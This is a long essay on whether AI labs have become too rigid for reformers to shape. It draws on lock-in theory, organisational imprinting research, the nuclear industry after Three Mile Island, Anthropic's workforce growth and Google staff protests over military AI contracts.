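# Has the formative window for AI institutions already closed?

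## What does it mean to say that the formative window has closed?

An institution's formative window is the period in which people can easily set its norms, structure and purpose, and in which what they set tends to last. The idea matters to anyone deciding where to put their effort to influence how artificial intelligence turns out. The companies that build the most capable models have grown from small research groups into very large businesses with close dealings with governments. Governments and professional bodies have begun to set up committees, regulators and panels to constrain these companies. If the window has closed for the companies but not for the newer bodies, the same effort may now have more influence in the newer bodies.

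Someone with ten working years to give could join a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, and try to change how it tests them or how it treats warnings from its own staff. She could instead go to a standards committee, a regulator's office or a United Nations panel that is still settling its procedures. She would be close to the decisions at the lab, but she would work among thousands of colleagues with habits of their own. A committee might let her write the rule herself, though it might not be binding.

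### The labs and the newer bodies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were investing $110 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which Martin Cid Magazine describes as a structure that legally binds a company to a mission alongside profit. Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so its freedom to act depends on a much older parent company.

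Standards organisations write technical specifications for how to test, document or manage a product. ISO and IEC do this worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC do it in Europe. Experts whose employers pay for their time do much of the drafting. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract gives it force. European Union law gives harmonised standards force indirectly, by presuming that a firm that follows one meets the law.

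Regulators can demand information and impose penalties. The main new example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, work alongside regulators. They test models and advise ministers, but most have no power to stop a release.

The international institutions are younger and weaker still. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue. These can issue reports and hold meetings, but they cannot compel anyone to act. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, describes a fragmented field of bodies with overlapping mandates.

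### Early plasticity, later rigidity

The best-known statement of the underlying idea is in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares history to molten glass that a glassblower can work into many shapes until it cools and sets. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". An institution's plasticity is how readily it changes when someone tries to change it. Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement has become very hard or impossible to reverse.

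MacAskill's institutional example is the US Constitution. Delegates wrote it in about four months, and the country amended it eleven times in the first six years but only once in the past fifty. In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 interview by Patel, he said that moments of plasticity come "during the formation of a new institution" and that the norms set then can persist, whether good or bad.

The amendment record fits the pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* divides the US Constitution's history into thirds and counts fifteen amendments, then seven, then five. Some of that decline may only mean that people made the easy changes first, since a country needs to adopt a right to free speech only once. Judges have also changed how the old words are interpreted, which reduces the need for formal amendments. Even so, people are frustrated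 with the text. The historian Jill Lepore (2026) argues in *Constitution was made to be amended. So what’s stopping us?* that it desperately needs updating.

A rigid rule does not necessarily last, either. *The Function of Article V* (2014), a law review article on the U.S. Constitution's amendment procedure, cites comparative studies in which constitutions that are hard to amend tend to be short-lived, though the American one is an exception. By the same logic, a lab's charter that nobody can amend might end up being replaced.

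MacAskill has since become more careful about the word "lock-in". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature is locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. This covers arrangements that the people in charge could change but never will, which is a realistic worry about a company controlled by a few people. MacAskill adds that leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure their power for the next twenty. The point of no return may therefore pass well before anything looks permanent.

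The economist Robin Hanson replied to the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thinks MacAskill confuses a single power taking over and freezing its values with open competition gradually favouring the fittest values. Most of the post concerns artificial minds and the far future, but Hanson also objects that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. MacAskill himself gave some evidence for this when he told Patel that the largest 200 companies have a half-life of only ten years, and that an exceptional foundation will probably slide towards the average as new people replace the original ones.

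That is a strong objection to the glass metaphor but a weaker one to the idea of a formative window, because institutions can change even when nobody can change them deliberately. A lab's values could shift a long way in ten years under pressure from customers and rivals, while everyone who tried to change them on purpose failed. Hanson also worries that a central body strong enough to prevent bad lock-in would itself cause lock-in. People now founding international AI institutions have reason to take that seriously and to make sure their successors can amend what they write.

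In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) complained that MacAskill never offers a metric of plasticity, or much evidence that the present age is plastic at all. He also found almost nothing in the book about the institutions that keep a society open to rival values, and noticed that most of its examples of lasting lock-in are the work of conquerors. If Schliesser is right, lock-in is often imposed by people rather than happening by itself, as when molten glass cools, so we should ask who made a rigid lab rigid and whether they could undo it.

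MacAskill judges a change by its significance, its persistence and its contingency, meaning whether it would have happened anyway. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, doubts that any historical case in MacAskill's book convincingly meets all three criteria. He argues that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that is a short time compared with the million years the book considers. This objection is much weaker for a single organisation, where creating a safety rule that lasts fifteen years, and would not otherwise have existed, is a worthwhile achievement for a career.

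So the claim that a whole civilisation takes its lasting form only once looks doubtful, but some features of some institutions are still easier to shape at the start than later. How much easier is an empirical question, which researchers study under the name of imprinting, the process by which an organisation takes on features of its founders or surroundings and keeps them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

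The glass metaphor leaves out a drawback of acting early, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air.

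*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the difficulty of controlling a technology later to the interests that form around it and want it to continue. It also finds that experience refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. Civil aviation became extremely safe, although nobody could calculate every way an aircraft might fail, because a limited number of competent operators built precaution into equipment and training. The article offers less hope for AI, which it lists among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities and a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones.

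Collingridge thought the problem could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. His remedies included keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later.

Collingridge was writing about technologies. Applying his argument to institutions is an analogy, though it seems a fair one. In 2015 nobody could be sure which AI research group would matter or what rules it would need. Similarly, a member of a new UN panel can now help set its procedures, but she doesn't know whether any government will heed its reports. If Collingridge's remedies carry over, she should probably spend less early effort on particular rules and more on how the panel will revise them.

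Much of the writing about closing windows concerns a deadline instead. Sucha (2025), in *Before AGI arrives*, gives democracies until about 2030 to establish effective governance, because artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, might arrive by then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more loosely, from the history of the internet, that the opportunity to set up good rules may not last. MacAskill, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, said haste is needed because human institutions do not speed up when technology does. None of this is evidence that the labs have become hard to change, since a deadline can pass while an institution is still flexible. But a deadline does affect the value of the ten years, because a regulator that needs six years to become effective is much less useful if the decisive choices are made in the next four.

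### Two claims that people run together

"The window has closed at the labs, so go to the newer bodies" contains two separate claims, that the labs have become hard to change and that leverage has moved elsewhere. Leverage, the expected effect of a given effort, depends on how much an institution controls as well as on how easily it can be changed.

The labs could have become harder to influence without newer institutions offering more leverage, as the US AI Safety Institute shows. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), the government dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years. Someone who gave up on changing a lab and helped build the institute instead could have shaped it easily, but so could the next administration. Institutions outside government can be fragile too, and the same paper notes that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in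 2024. A deeper obstacle may be that, as IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* argues, a few firms already held the data, talent and computing power, and built the technology's foundations before the question of governing it came up. Chatham House warns that recent governance efforts risk documenting this state of affairs instead of shaping it.

Leverage can also move away from a lab that has not hardened at all. Suppose a lab still rewrites its testing policy whenever a few senior researchers press for it, while a European committee drafts a harmonised standard on testing that most large developers will follow in order to sell in Europe. An engineer could then affect a dozen companies by persuading the committee, but only one by persuading the lab.

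### Closed to whom, and on what

The window can be closed to some groups and still open to others. Founders with special voting shares may be able to redirect a company in a week. Staff need to act in large numbers or have skills the company cannot replace, and investors need votes or a funding round the company cannot do without. Outsiders mostly rely on publicity, the courts and whatever access the lab grants them. Governments can legislate or withhold contracts, so they may still be able to change a lab when its own employees cannot.

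A lab's culture (what staff do without instruction), strategy (what it builds and spends money on), legal control (the power to appoint directors and amend the charter) and public commitments (published promises, such as a safety policy) also become hard to change at different speeds. Management can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon, while a change of legal control may take years in court.

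Schliesser's complaint about the missing metric also applies here, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as evidence. An episode shows that a window is open if someone tried to change something, the change happened and lasted, and it probably would not have happened without the attempt. If nobody tried, the absence of change is not evidence that the window is open or closed.

| Feature of the lab | Would count for closure | Would count against closure |
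|---|---|---|
| Culture | Staff object repeatedly, and practice stays the same or the objectors leave | Staff win a change in practice that outlasts the people who asked for it |
| Strategy | The lab keeps to its plans despite strong evidence of danger | The lab delays or drops a profitable product because someone made the case |
| Legal control | Attempts to replace directors or amend the charter fail, whoever makes them | A court, a state official or a shareholder vote forces an amendment |
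| Public commitments | The text changes only in the direction that the business already favours | The lab adds a costly promise under pressure and keeps it when rivals do not |

Public commitments are the easiest of these to misread. A lab that drops a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep is certainly changing, but it was hardly worth working ten years for a promise that anyone could delete the next year.

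The claim about leverage needs a different kind of evidence. Good evidence would be a lab changing what it does, to its own disadvantage, because a standard, a regulator or an international body required it. A standard that matches what the labs were already doing would count against the claim, however open the drafting had been. Showing that outsiders can still join a committee or comment on a draft is not enough, because the labs can join too, and a young body that is open to everyone is vulnerable to capture, meaning control by the industry it is meant to constrain.

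## How far do founding conditions fix what an organisation becomes?

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe raised this question in a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*. He noticed that organisations of one type tend to appear in bursts, and that the type often keeps the structure it had in its first decades. American farming and retailing, which are older than the factory, still relied heavily on family labour in the mid-twentieth century, while industries that developed later employed many more clerks and professionals. Founders have to build with the money, skills, laws and ideas about management available to them, and the structure they create can last after those conditions have changed.

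Stinchcombe offered three explanations for why organisations keep the structures they were founded with. The old structure may still be the best way to do the job, tradition and vested interests may protect it, or the organisation may face so little competition that it never has to improve. Only tradition and vested interests make deliberate change hard. A lab that keeps a habit from its first year because it still works could drop it next month if it stopped working. So the age of a practice is weak evidence of whether the window has closed.

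*Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) sets out the three-part definition of imprinting that Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave in 2013. An organisation goes through a brief sensitive period in which it is unusually open to its surroundings. During that period it takes on features that reflect those surroundings, and it keeps them even though the surroundings later change a great deal.

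Favero and colleagues complain that much of the research assumes this process instead of explaining it. Researchers typically measure one thing at the founding and another years later, and report that the two are correlated, without finding out who maintained the feature in between. Victoria Johnson's 2007 study of the founding of the Paris Opera is one exception. On her account, people do the imprinting and argue over it as they do. She found that the founder chose and combined elements of his surroundings, and that powerful backers and opponents influenced which ones he could use.

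### Why founding features last

Routines are the simplest reason founding conditions persist. People learn a way of working, and other practices come to depend on it. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, give the example of training, which is more worthwhile in a firm whose other policies keep people from leaving, so changing one policy disrupts the other. If a lab's launch calendar allows two weeks for safety testing, someone who wants two months has to change the release dates, the computing time bookings and whatever the sales team has promised.

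Recruitment also preserves the original model. Founders hire people who suit it, and people who dislike it stay away or leave. If so, staff turnover should be lower in firms where the first chief executive stayed longer. Baron and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. Turnover was lower in those firms, but the effect shrank somewhat and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for changes in the firm's model.

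Vested interests also help an early strategy last, because the departments that gain influence from it defend it. In a firm that set out to be first to market, for example, that might be the research department. Favero and colleagues cite Warren Boeker (1989), who found that how well a firm's first strategy lasted depended on which department had gained influence from it and on how much of the company the founding managers still owned.

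Legitimacy works through expectations. Staff, customers and investors come to see certain features as defining the organisation, and they feel cheated when these change. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a university, which routinely replaces its textbooks but would find it extremely hard to switch from liberal arts to vocational training.

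All four mechanisms help preserve bad features as well as good ones. They would help preserve a founding habit of rushing releases just as much as one of caution.

### The Stanford study of young technology firms

The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. *The Road Taken*, by Baron, Burton and Hannan, described the first 100 firms, and the sample later grew to more than 170. The firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. Almost all were at most ten years old, and most had at least ten employees. Interviewers asked founders what "model or blueprint", if any, they had started with, and asked current chief executives the same question about the present.

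They sorted the answers by what binds staff to the firm, whom the firm hires and what controls the work. That allows 36 combinations, but most firms with a coherent model fell into one of five. The earliest papers also had a "factory" model, which later papers replaced with bureaucracy and autocracy. The last column below gives the number of firms whose chief executive still held the founder's model, out of the 153 for which Baron and colleagues could classify both models. This count includes firms that differed from a model on one point.

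| Founder's model | What binds staff | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work | Firms that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional norms | 8 of 15 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit the culture | Peers and culture | 15 of 21 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with skills for the task | Peers and culture | 26 of 50 |
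| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6 of 9 |
| Autocracy | Money | People with skills for the task | The boss's direct oversight | 4 of 10 |
| No clear model | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 26 of 48 |

We shouldn't conclude from this project that mission-driven companies are especially likely, or especially unlikely, to lose their founding character. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (Hannan, Burton and Baron, 1996) reported that among the project's first 100 firms, the star and commitment models, which are built on talent and shared purpose, were less stable than the engineering and factory models. That pattern did not hold in the larger sample, where commitment was the most durable model and star firms kept theirs about as often as engineering firms did. But the groups are tiny, and if we count only exact matches, six of the eleven commitment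 firms kept their model.

The more robust finding is that change was common. About half the firms had altered some part of the founder's blueprint by the time the researchers arrived, although the typical firm was only six years old. Much of the change was towards formal procedures. Nine founders had started with the bureaucratic model, but thirty chief executives held it by the time of the study. Among the firms with usable data on turnover, 57% of those still led by a founder had kept the whole blueprint, compared with 23% of those led by someone else.

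Even so, the founder's ideas left traces. In related work, the founder's model predicted how much management a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. This is probably the project's best evidence for imprinting. It also eases the worry that founders had rewritten their memories to suit the present. If everyone had been describing the current firm, the current chief executive's answers should have predicted better.

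#### What changing the model cost

Staff turnover averaged about 13% a year. In the simplest equation Baron and colleagues report, predicted turnover was about 7% for a firm that kept its blueprint and about 21% for one that changed all three parts of it. They put the gap at only about four points because they squared the difference between two square roots instead of squaring each root before subtracting. The association held when they controlled for the firm's size, age, industry and changes of chief executive.

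Long-serving staff seem to have been the ones who left. Firms that had changed more had a smaller share of staff with five years' service and a larger share hired in the past six months, even after allowing for recent turnover. Turnover at these rates quickly changes a firm's staff. At 13% a year, 57% of an original group remains after four years, but at 26% less than 30% does. Among the 54 firms with data, higher turnover was associated with slower revenue growth.

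Hannan and colleagues then tracked 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the risk of failure, but with so few failures this estimate is very imprecise, and the reported figures are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a ninefold one. Bringing in an outside chief executive made no clear difference to the risk. No firm with a commitment founder failed, but there were only eleven such firms. Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on a firm's chances of going public.

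Among the 42 firms that went public, those that had changed the blueprint under existing leadership grew in market value about 5% more slowly each month. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported this as a nearly sixfold difference in valuation, which is the monthly gap compounded over three years. But the researchers' own equation has the gap fade slightly each month, which reduces the difference to less than fourfold. That would still be a large penalty, but the estimate rests on a few dozen firms during a stock market boom and crash.

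It is hard to be sure that the changes caused the trouble. The researchers did not know when each firm had changed its model, so in the turnover study the departures could have come before the change. The later study avoids that problem by looking only at what happened after the interviews. But a firm may well change its model because of problems that are not yet visible to outsiders, and those problems could also explain the later trouble. In the turnover study, the researchers checked for downsizing, financial turmoil and changes of strategy, and the result held, which is some reassurance.

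The sample also leaves out firms that failed before they reached ten employees or appeared in a business directory, so it would miss any founding models that cause firms to fail very young. It contains nothing like a frontier lab. The median firm had about 40 employees and the largest fewer than 1,700, so the study covers the stage that the labs passed through some years ago.

For someone deciding where to work, the lesson is that firms often change their founding models but lose experienced staff when they do. Nothing here suggests that a young firm becomes impossible to change after a few years, but leaders who know this will happen have a reason to refuse reform. The study measured how firms treat their employees, not their attitude to risk or to the public, so extending its findings to those attitudes is a guess.

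### Which model does each lab resemble?

OpenAI's early recruiting looks like the star model, since it attracted well-known researchers from universities and large companies by promising work at the frontier. Anthropic looks closer to the commitment model. Its founders knew each other from OpenAI, and it has emphasised shared purpose in hiring. Google DeepMind began much like a star firm with close ties to academic science, and now works within Google's formal procedures.

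These are rough matches. Baron and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their five models apply beyond Silicon Valley's young technology firms of the time. The labs also now pay so well that it is hard to tell whether purpose, interesting work or money keeps people there. All three labs have presumably adopted more formal procedures as they have grown.

If the match is right for Anthropic, its founding norms may be fairly durable while the early staff believe in them. A visible breach could then do disproportionate damage, because the people most attached to the norms would be the most likely to leave, and they would also have resisted the next breach. In the Stanford data, firms that abandoned the star or commitment model without adopting another coherent model had some of the highest turnover. Such departures would make the lab easier to change, though mainly for whoever was in charge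 of hiring the replacements.

### Does age or size make an organisation rigid?

In 1984 Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of structural inertia, meaning resistance to change that comes from an organisation's routines, investments and obligations. They argued that customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. In their view, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure day after day to meet these demands, and the consistency that makes it perform well also makes it hard to change.

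Hannan and Freeman thought an organisation's mission was the hardest feature to change, followed by its form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. They expected older organisations to be more rigid, but they were less sure about the effect of size. A large organisation has to pass decisions through more layers, but it also has the resources to experiment and survive a mistake.

Researchers have since tested the theory on newspapers, wineries, hospitals, airlines, radio stations and car makers, among others. Hannan and colleagues say that most of these studies claim to support it. But many of them test whether change is harmful, which is a different question from whether old or large organisations change less. Barnett and Carroll (1995) reviewed the evidence on why organisations change and what happens when they do in *Modeling Internal Organizational-Change*, and called it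 "fragmentary and occasionally contradictory".

There is reasonably good evidence that organisations become more rigid with age. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2014) defines rigidity as a decline with age in how fast an organisation can change its structure, and patent data suggest that older firms do change more slowly. *Why Are Firms Rigid?* (de Figueiredo, Rawley and Rider, 2015) studied 2,814 hedge fund firms between 1994 and 2005 and found that older firms launched new kinds of fund less often.

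The study also compared firms' returns before and after a launch to try to work out why old firms launched fewer new funds. If investors distrusted new ventures by old firms, those firms would need an especially good record to launch anything, but their records were worse than those of young firms that launched. If launching simply took old firms more effort, they would pursue only their best ideas and the new funds should do well, but these also did worse than young firms' funds. The remaining explanation is internal politics, which lets through the pet projects of powerful people and blocks better ones.

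The reasoning assumes that old and young firms have equally good ideas to choose from. If older firms had run out of good ideas, their new funds would also do worse. Still, hedge funds tend to have little bureaucracy, so the possibility that they suffer from political rigidity is a reason to doubt that a lab will stay flexible just because its staff dislike hierarchy.

An organisation's rate of change depends on more than its age. In *Resetting the Clock*, Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) found that it also depended on how often the organisation had changed before and how recently. Organisations seem to get into the habit of changing, and the habit fades if they stop. A lab that has just rewritten its structure may therefore be more likely to rewrite it again than one that has changed nothing for five years.

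The usual argument that the window at the labs has closed relies mostly on their size, but size is the predictor of inertia that this research is least certain about. Age has better support, and the labs are young, with OpenAI at eleven years old and Anthropic at five. A lab with thousands of employees may be hard to change for other reasons, but the general research on inertia does not establish that it is.

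### Windows that open again

Marquis and Tilcsik's definition allows for more than one sensitive period. They argued that later transitions, whether they start inside or outside the organisation, can make it receptive again. According to Favero and colleagues, an old imprint may then persist, perhaps for a new purpose; become more deeply ingrained; decay, for instance after a change of management or a run of poor results; or combine with a new imprint and turn into something else.

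De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, studied a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Ordinary members preserved the founders' values. New leaders then reshaped these values and combined them with others, which produced what the researchers call a "sedimented imprint", with newer layers on top of the original one. The original values persisted, but their function and how they were expressed changed over time.

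The study covers only one small organisation, so it shows what can happen but not how often. But it suggests that checking whether people still use the same words is a poor test of whether a founding norm has survived. A lab that used "openness" in its first year to mean publishing research might still use the word, but now mainly to attract recruits.

The theory of repeated sensitive periods can never be proved wrong if we call a period sensitive whenever an organisation turns out to have changed. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen addressed a similar difficulty in a 2007 article on critical junctures, the term political scientists use for turning points in the history of institutions. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. In their account, a juncture is more critical the more that likelihood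 rises and the longer the consequences last relative to the juncture itself.

Under this definition, a critical juncture can end without any change. People may have had a real chance to change an institution and missed it, so the historian has to find out which options were open at the time and how close anyone came to taking them. One institution can also be at a juncture while those around it are not. Even within a single lab, it could be undecided who controls it but settled what it sells.

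Capoccia and Kelemen's approach is useful for judging the labs, but it requires a lot of evidence. We would need to know which options a lab's board or executives seriously considered and rejected, and companies rarely publish that.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is a well-documented case of an industry that changed late. By 1979 utilities were running about 70 reactors and had invested huge sums in them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed history of what followed, argues that the utilities had brought habits from coal-fired power stations to their reactors. Managers were used to running a plant hard and fixing what broke, and head offices often left the reactors to local staff. This is imprinting in Stinchcombe's sense, since the utilities had learned to run power stations long before reactors existed.

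On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious harm, but nobody had made sure the Three Mile Island operators learned from it.

A presidential commission under John Kemeny blamed attitudes and organisation more than equipment, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff also came from the nuclear navy. INPO thus brought the navy's strict attitude to procedure and training into an industry that had started with different habits.

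INPO sends teams to inspect plants, grades them and shares lessons from mishaps. It cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. Its influence came largely from the companies' chief executives, who saw how their plants compared with their peers', and from the federal regulator, which could shut plants. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much success. After the shutdown, it pressed the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

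This meets the previous section's test for an open window. People tried to change how the industry ran its plants, the change lasted for decades, and it seems unlikely that the utilities would have made it on their own. The reform had limits. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. But by then emergency shutdowns had become much rarer across the industry.

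The utilities could not rebuild their reactors, but they didn't need to. They changed training, supervision and how they shared information instead. So heavy investment can fix what an organisation owns without fixing how people run it, which matters for AI labs that have committed themselves to enormous data centres.

The conditions may be hard to repeat, though. As Rees's title suggests, every utility was at the mercy of the worst one, because a second accident anywhere could have turned the public and the regulator against all of them. An AI company, by contrast, might expect to gain customers from a rival's disaster. The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could shut plants, and a model of good practice in the navy.

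That reopening also took an accident. Reformers can't choose when one will happen, but they can have a workable proposal ready and be known to the people who will need it. The harm from Three Mile Island was also fairly limited, because the containment building held and little radiation escaped. Anyone relying on a crisis to make AI labs open to change again is assuming that the harm from the first big AI accident will be as limited.

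## Can staff still shape a lab that employs thousands?

Reformers who don't want to wait for an accident often look to a lab's own staff. Researchers and engineers know what the lab is doing before outsiders do, and until recently the lab could not build anything without them. Their chances of changing the lab depend partly on how many there are and how long they have worked there.

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish them before listing its shares. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from press reports. In March, Tetley (2026) relayed one from the Financial Times, in which two unnamed people put the headcount at about 4,500 and the target for the end of the year at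 about 8,000. Google DeepMind's headcount is the hardest to determine, since its parent company, Alphabet, reports only a group-wide figure.

### How new the workforce is

Suppose a lab's headcount grows at a steady rate g, and staff leave at a steady rate d however long they have been there. The lab was smaller s years ago by a factor of e^(−gs), so it hired fewer people then, and only a fraction e^(−ds) of those people remain. Multiplying the two gives the share of today's staff who have been there for more than s years:

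share with tenure above s = e^(−(g+d)s)

The median staff tenure is ln 2/(g + d), or about 0.69 divided by the sum of the two rates.

Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, a continuous growth rate (g) of about 0.99 a year. If nobody had left, the median tenure would be 8.4 months. If people left at 13% a year, the average in the Stanford study of young technology firms, the median would be 7.4 months.

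EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky reached a similar estimate, roughly nine months, and notes that it is his analysis and not a company disclosure. Nine months implies that g + d is about 0.92, or growth of 2.5 times a year if nobody leaves. The filing shows slightly faster growth, so his estimate may be a little long.

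| Growth in headcount | Staff leaving each year | Median tenure | Staff with under a year's tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times a year (Anthropic's recent rate) | None | 8 months | 63% |
| 2.7 times a year | 13% | 7 months | 68% |
| 50% a year | 13% | 15 months | 42% |
| 10% a year | 13% | 35 months | 21% |

The last two rows show where tenure would settle after some years of slower growth. The formula is only a rough guide, because companies hire in bursts and new recruits may leave sooner than longer-serving staff. A simple count gives a similar picture. Even if all 940 people at Anthropic at the end of 2024 had stayed, they would have made up less than 18% of its staff by September 2026. If OpenAI meets its target, at least 3,500 of its 8,000 employees will have joined since March.

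Headcount understates how much influence early staff still have, though. At least six of Anthropic's seven founders were still at the company in the second half of 2026, and a founder has far more influence than a new recruit in the sales team.

### Do new staff lose the founders' norms or take on new ones?

Anthropic's norms came from a small and unusual group. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of their early hires came from the AI safety community. The company had a safety team before it had a product. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on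 safety, and said "we remain true to our vision".

Five former employees can't tell us how more than 5,000 people behave, and they are probably more critical than those who stayed. But the company's reply is about its aims and doesn't really address the complaint. Better evidence would show whether staff now resolve conflicts between safety checks and launch dates differently than they did in 2022, but neither side offers any.

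The share of new staff gives some reason to believe the complaint. People learn how a company works mostly from their colleagues. When two thirds of the staff have been there for less than a year, any given colleague is probably new too, and may be passing on habits from Google or Meta. Kedrosky also thinks that having so many new staff may strain a company with a declared mission.

Someone trying to reform a lab might take the same numbers as good news, because newcomers have no old habits of the place to defend. If Anthropic kept growing at its recent rate, about two thirds of its staff in a year's time would have joined after today. Anyone who rewrote the induction course or the promotion criteria now would reach all of these newcomers without having to change anyone's mind. Very fast growth may be a second "sensitive period", as imprinting research uses the term.

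Growth probably both erodes any norm that nobody teaches and gives unusual power to the people who decide what newcomers learn. Those people are the founders and the managers they appoint, so an ordinary researcher gets little of this power unless she asks for the unglamorous job of training recruits. The opportunity also shrinks as hiring slows. At 10% growth a year, only about a fifth of the staff would be new each year, and existing norms would be much harder to replace.

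### Hiring for values

A lab can try to preserve its norms by hiring people who already hold them, because the share of staff who hold a norm moves towards the share among new hires. The gap closes at the rate g + d. Suppose 90% of a lab's staff would delay a launch over a safety concern, but only half of its new hires would. At Anthropic's rate of growth, and with 13% of staff leaving each year, the share would fall to 63% after one year and 54% after two. So within about two years, the lab's hiring standards would matter much more than what its early staff believed.

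Anthropic had to hire at least 4,360 people in 21 months, or more than 200 a month, and careful selection is difficult at that pace. The community that supplied its early staff is also partly turning against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. High pay makes screening less reliable too, because applicants who care mainly about money have an incentive to learn the answers interviewers want.

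*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Neither is a commitment to safety, though someone hired for independent judgment may be more willing to object to a bad decision.

Juniors also fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. This probably makes it harder for the lab to pass on its habits, because recruits in their first job have none from an earlier employer to unlearn.

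### What happened to staff bargaining power at Google

Employees who do not set policy can still influence it by threatening to make trouble, as Google's staff did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google employed tens of thousands of people at the time, so size alone does not make staff powerless.

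Their successors had much less success in 2026, when Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a protest letter. A researcher at Google DeepMind later put the number at around a thousand. Managers replied in a memo that the company worked with the military "proudly". Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

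The Maven campaign meets most of the test for an open window, since staff demanded a change and got one that Google was unlikely to make unprompted. But the change lasted less than seven years before Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. The 2026 campaign is evidence that the window has closed, at least for military contracts.

A former employee who had resigned over Maven offered two explanations. Layoffs across the industry have made people more nervous about their jobs, and Google learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. The unnamed DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the new deal. These are the opinions of two opponents of the contract, but they are consistent. To organize a petition, employees have to know about the problem and find one another, and Google had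 made both harder.

Google also faced different competition by 2026. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused them. Google's managers could therefore tell staff that refusing would be costly and would not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere.

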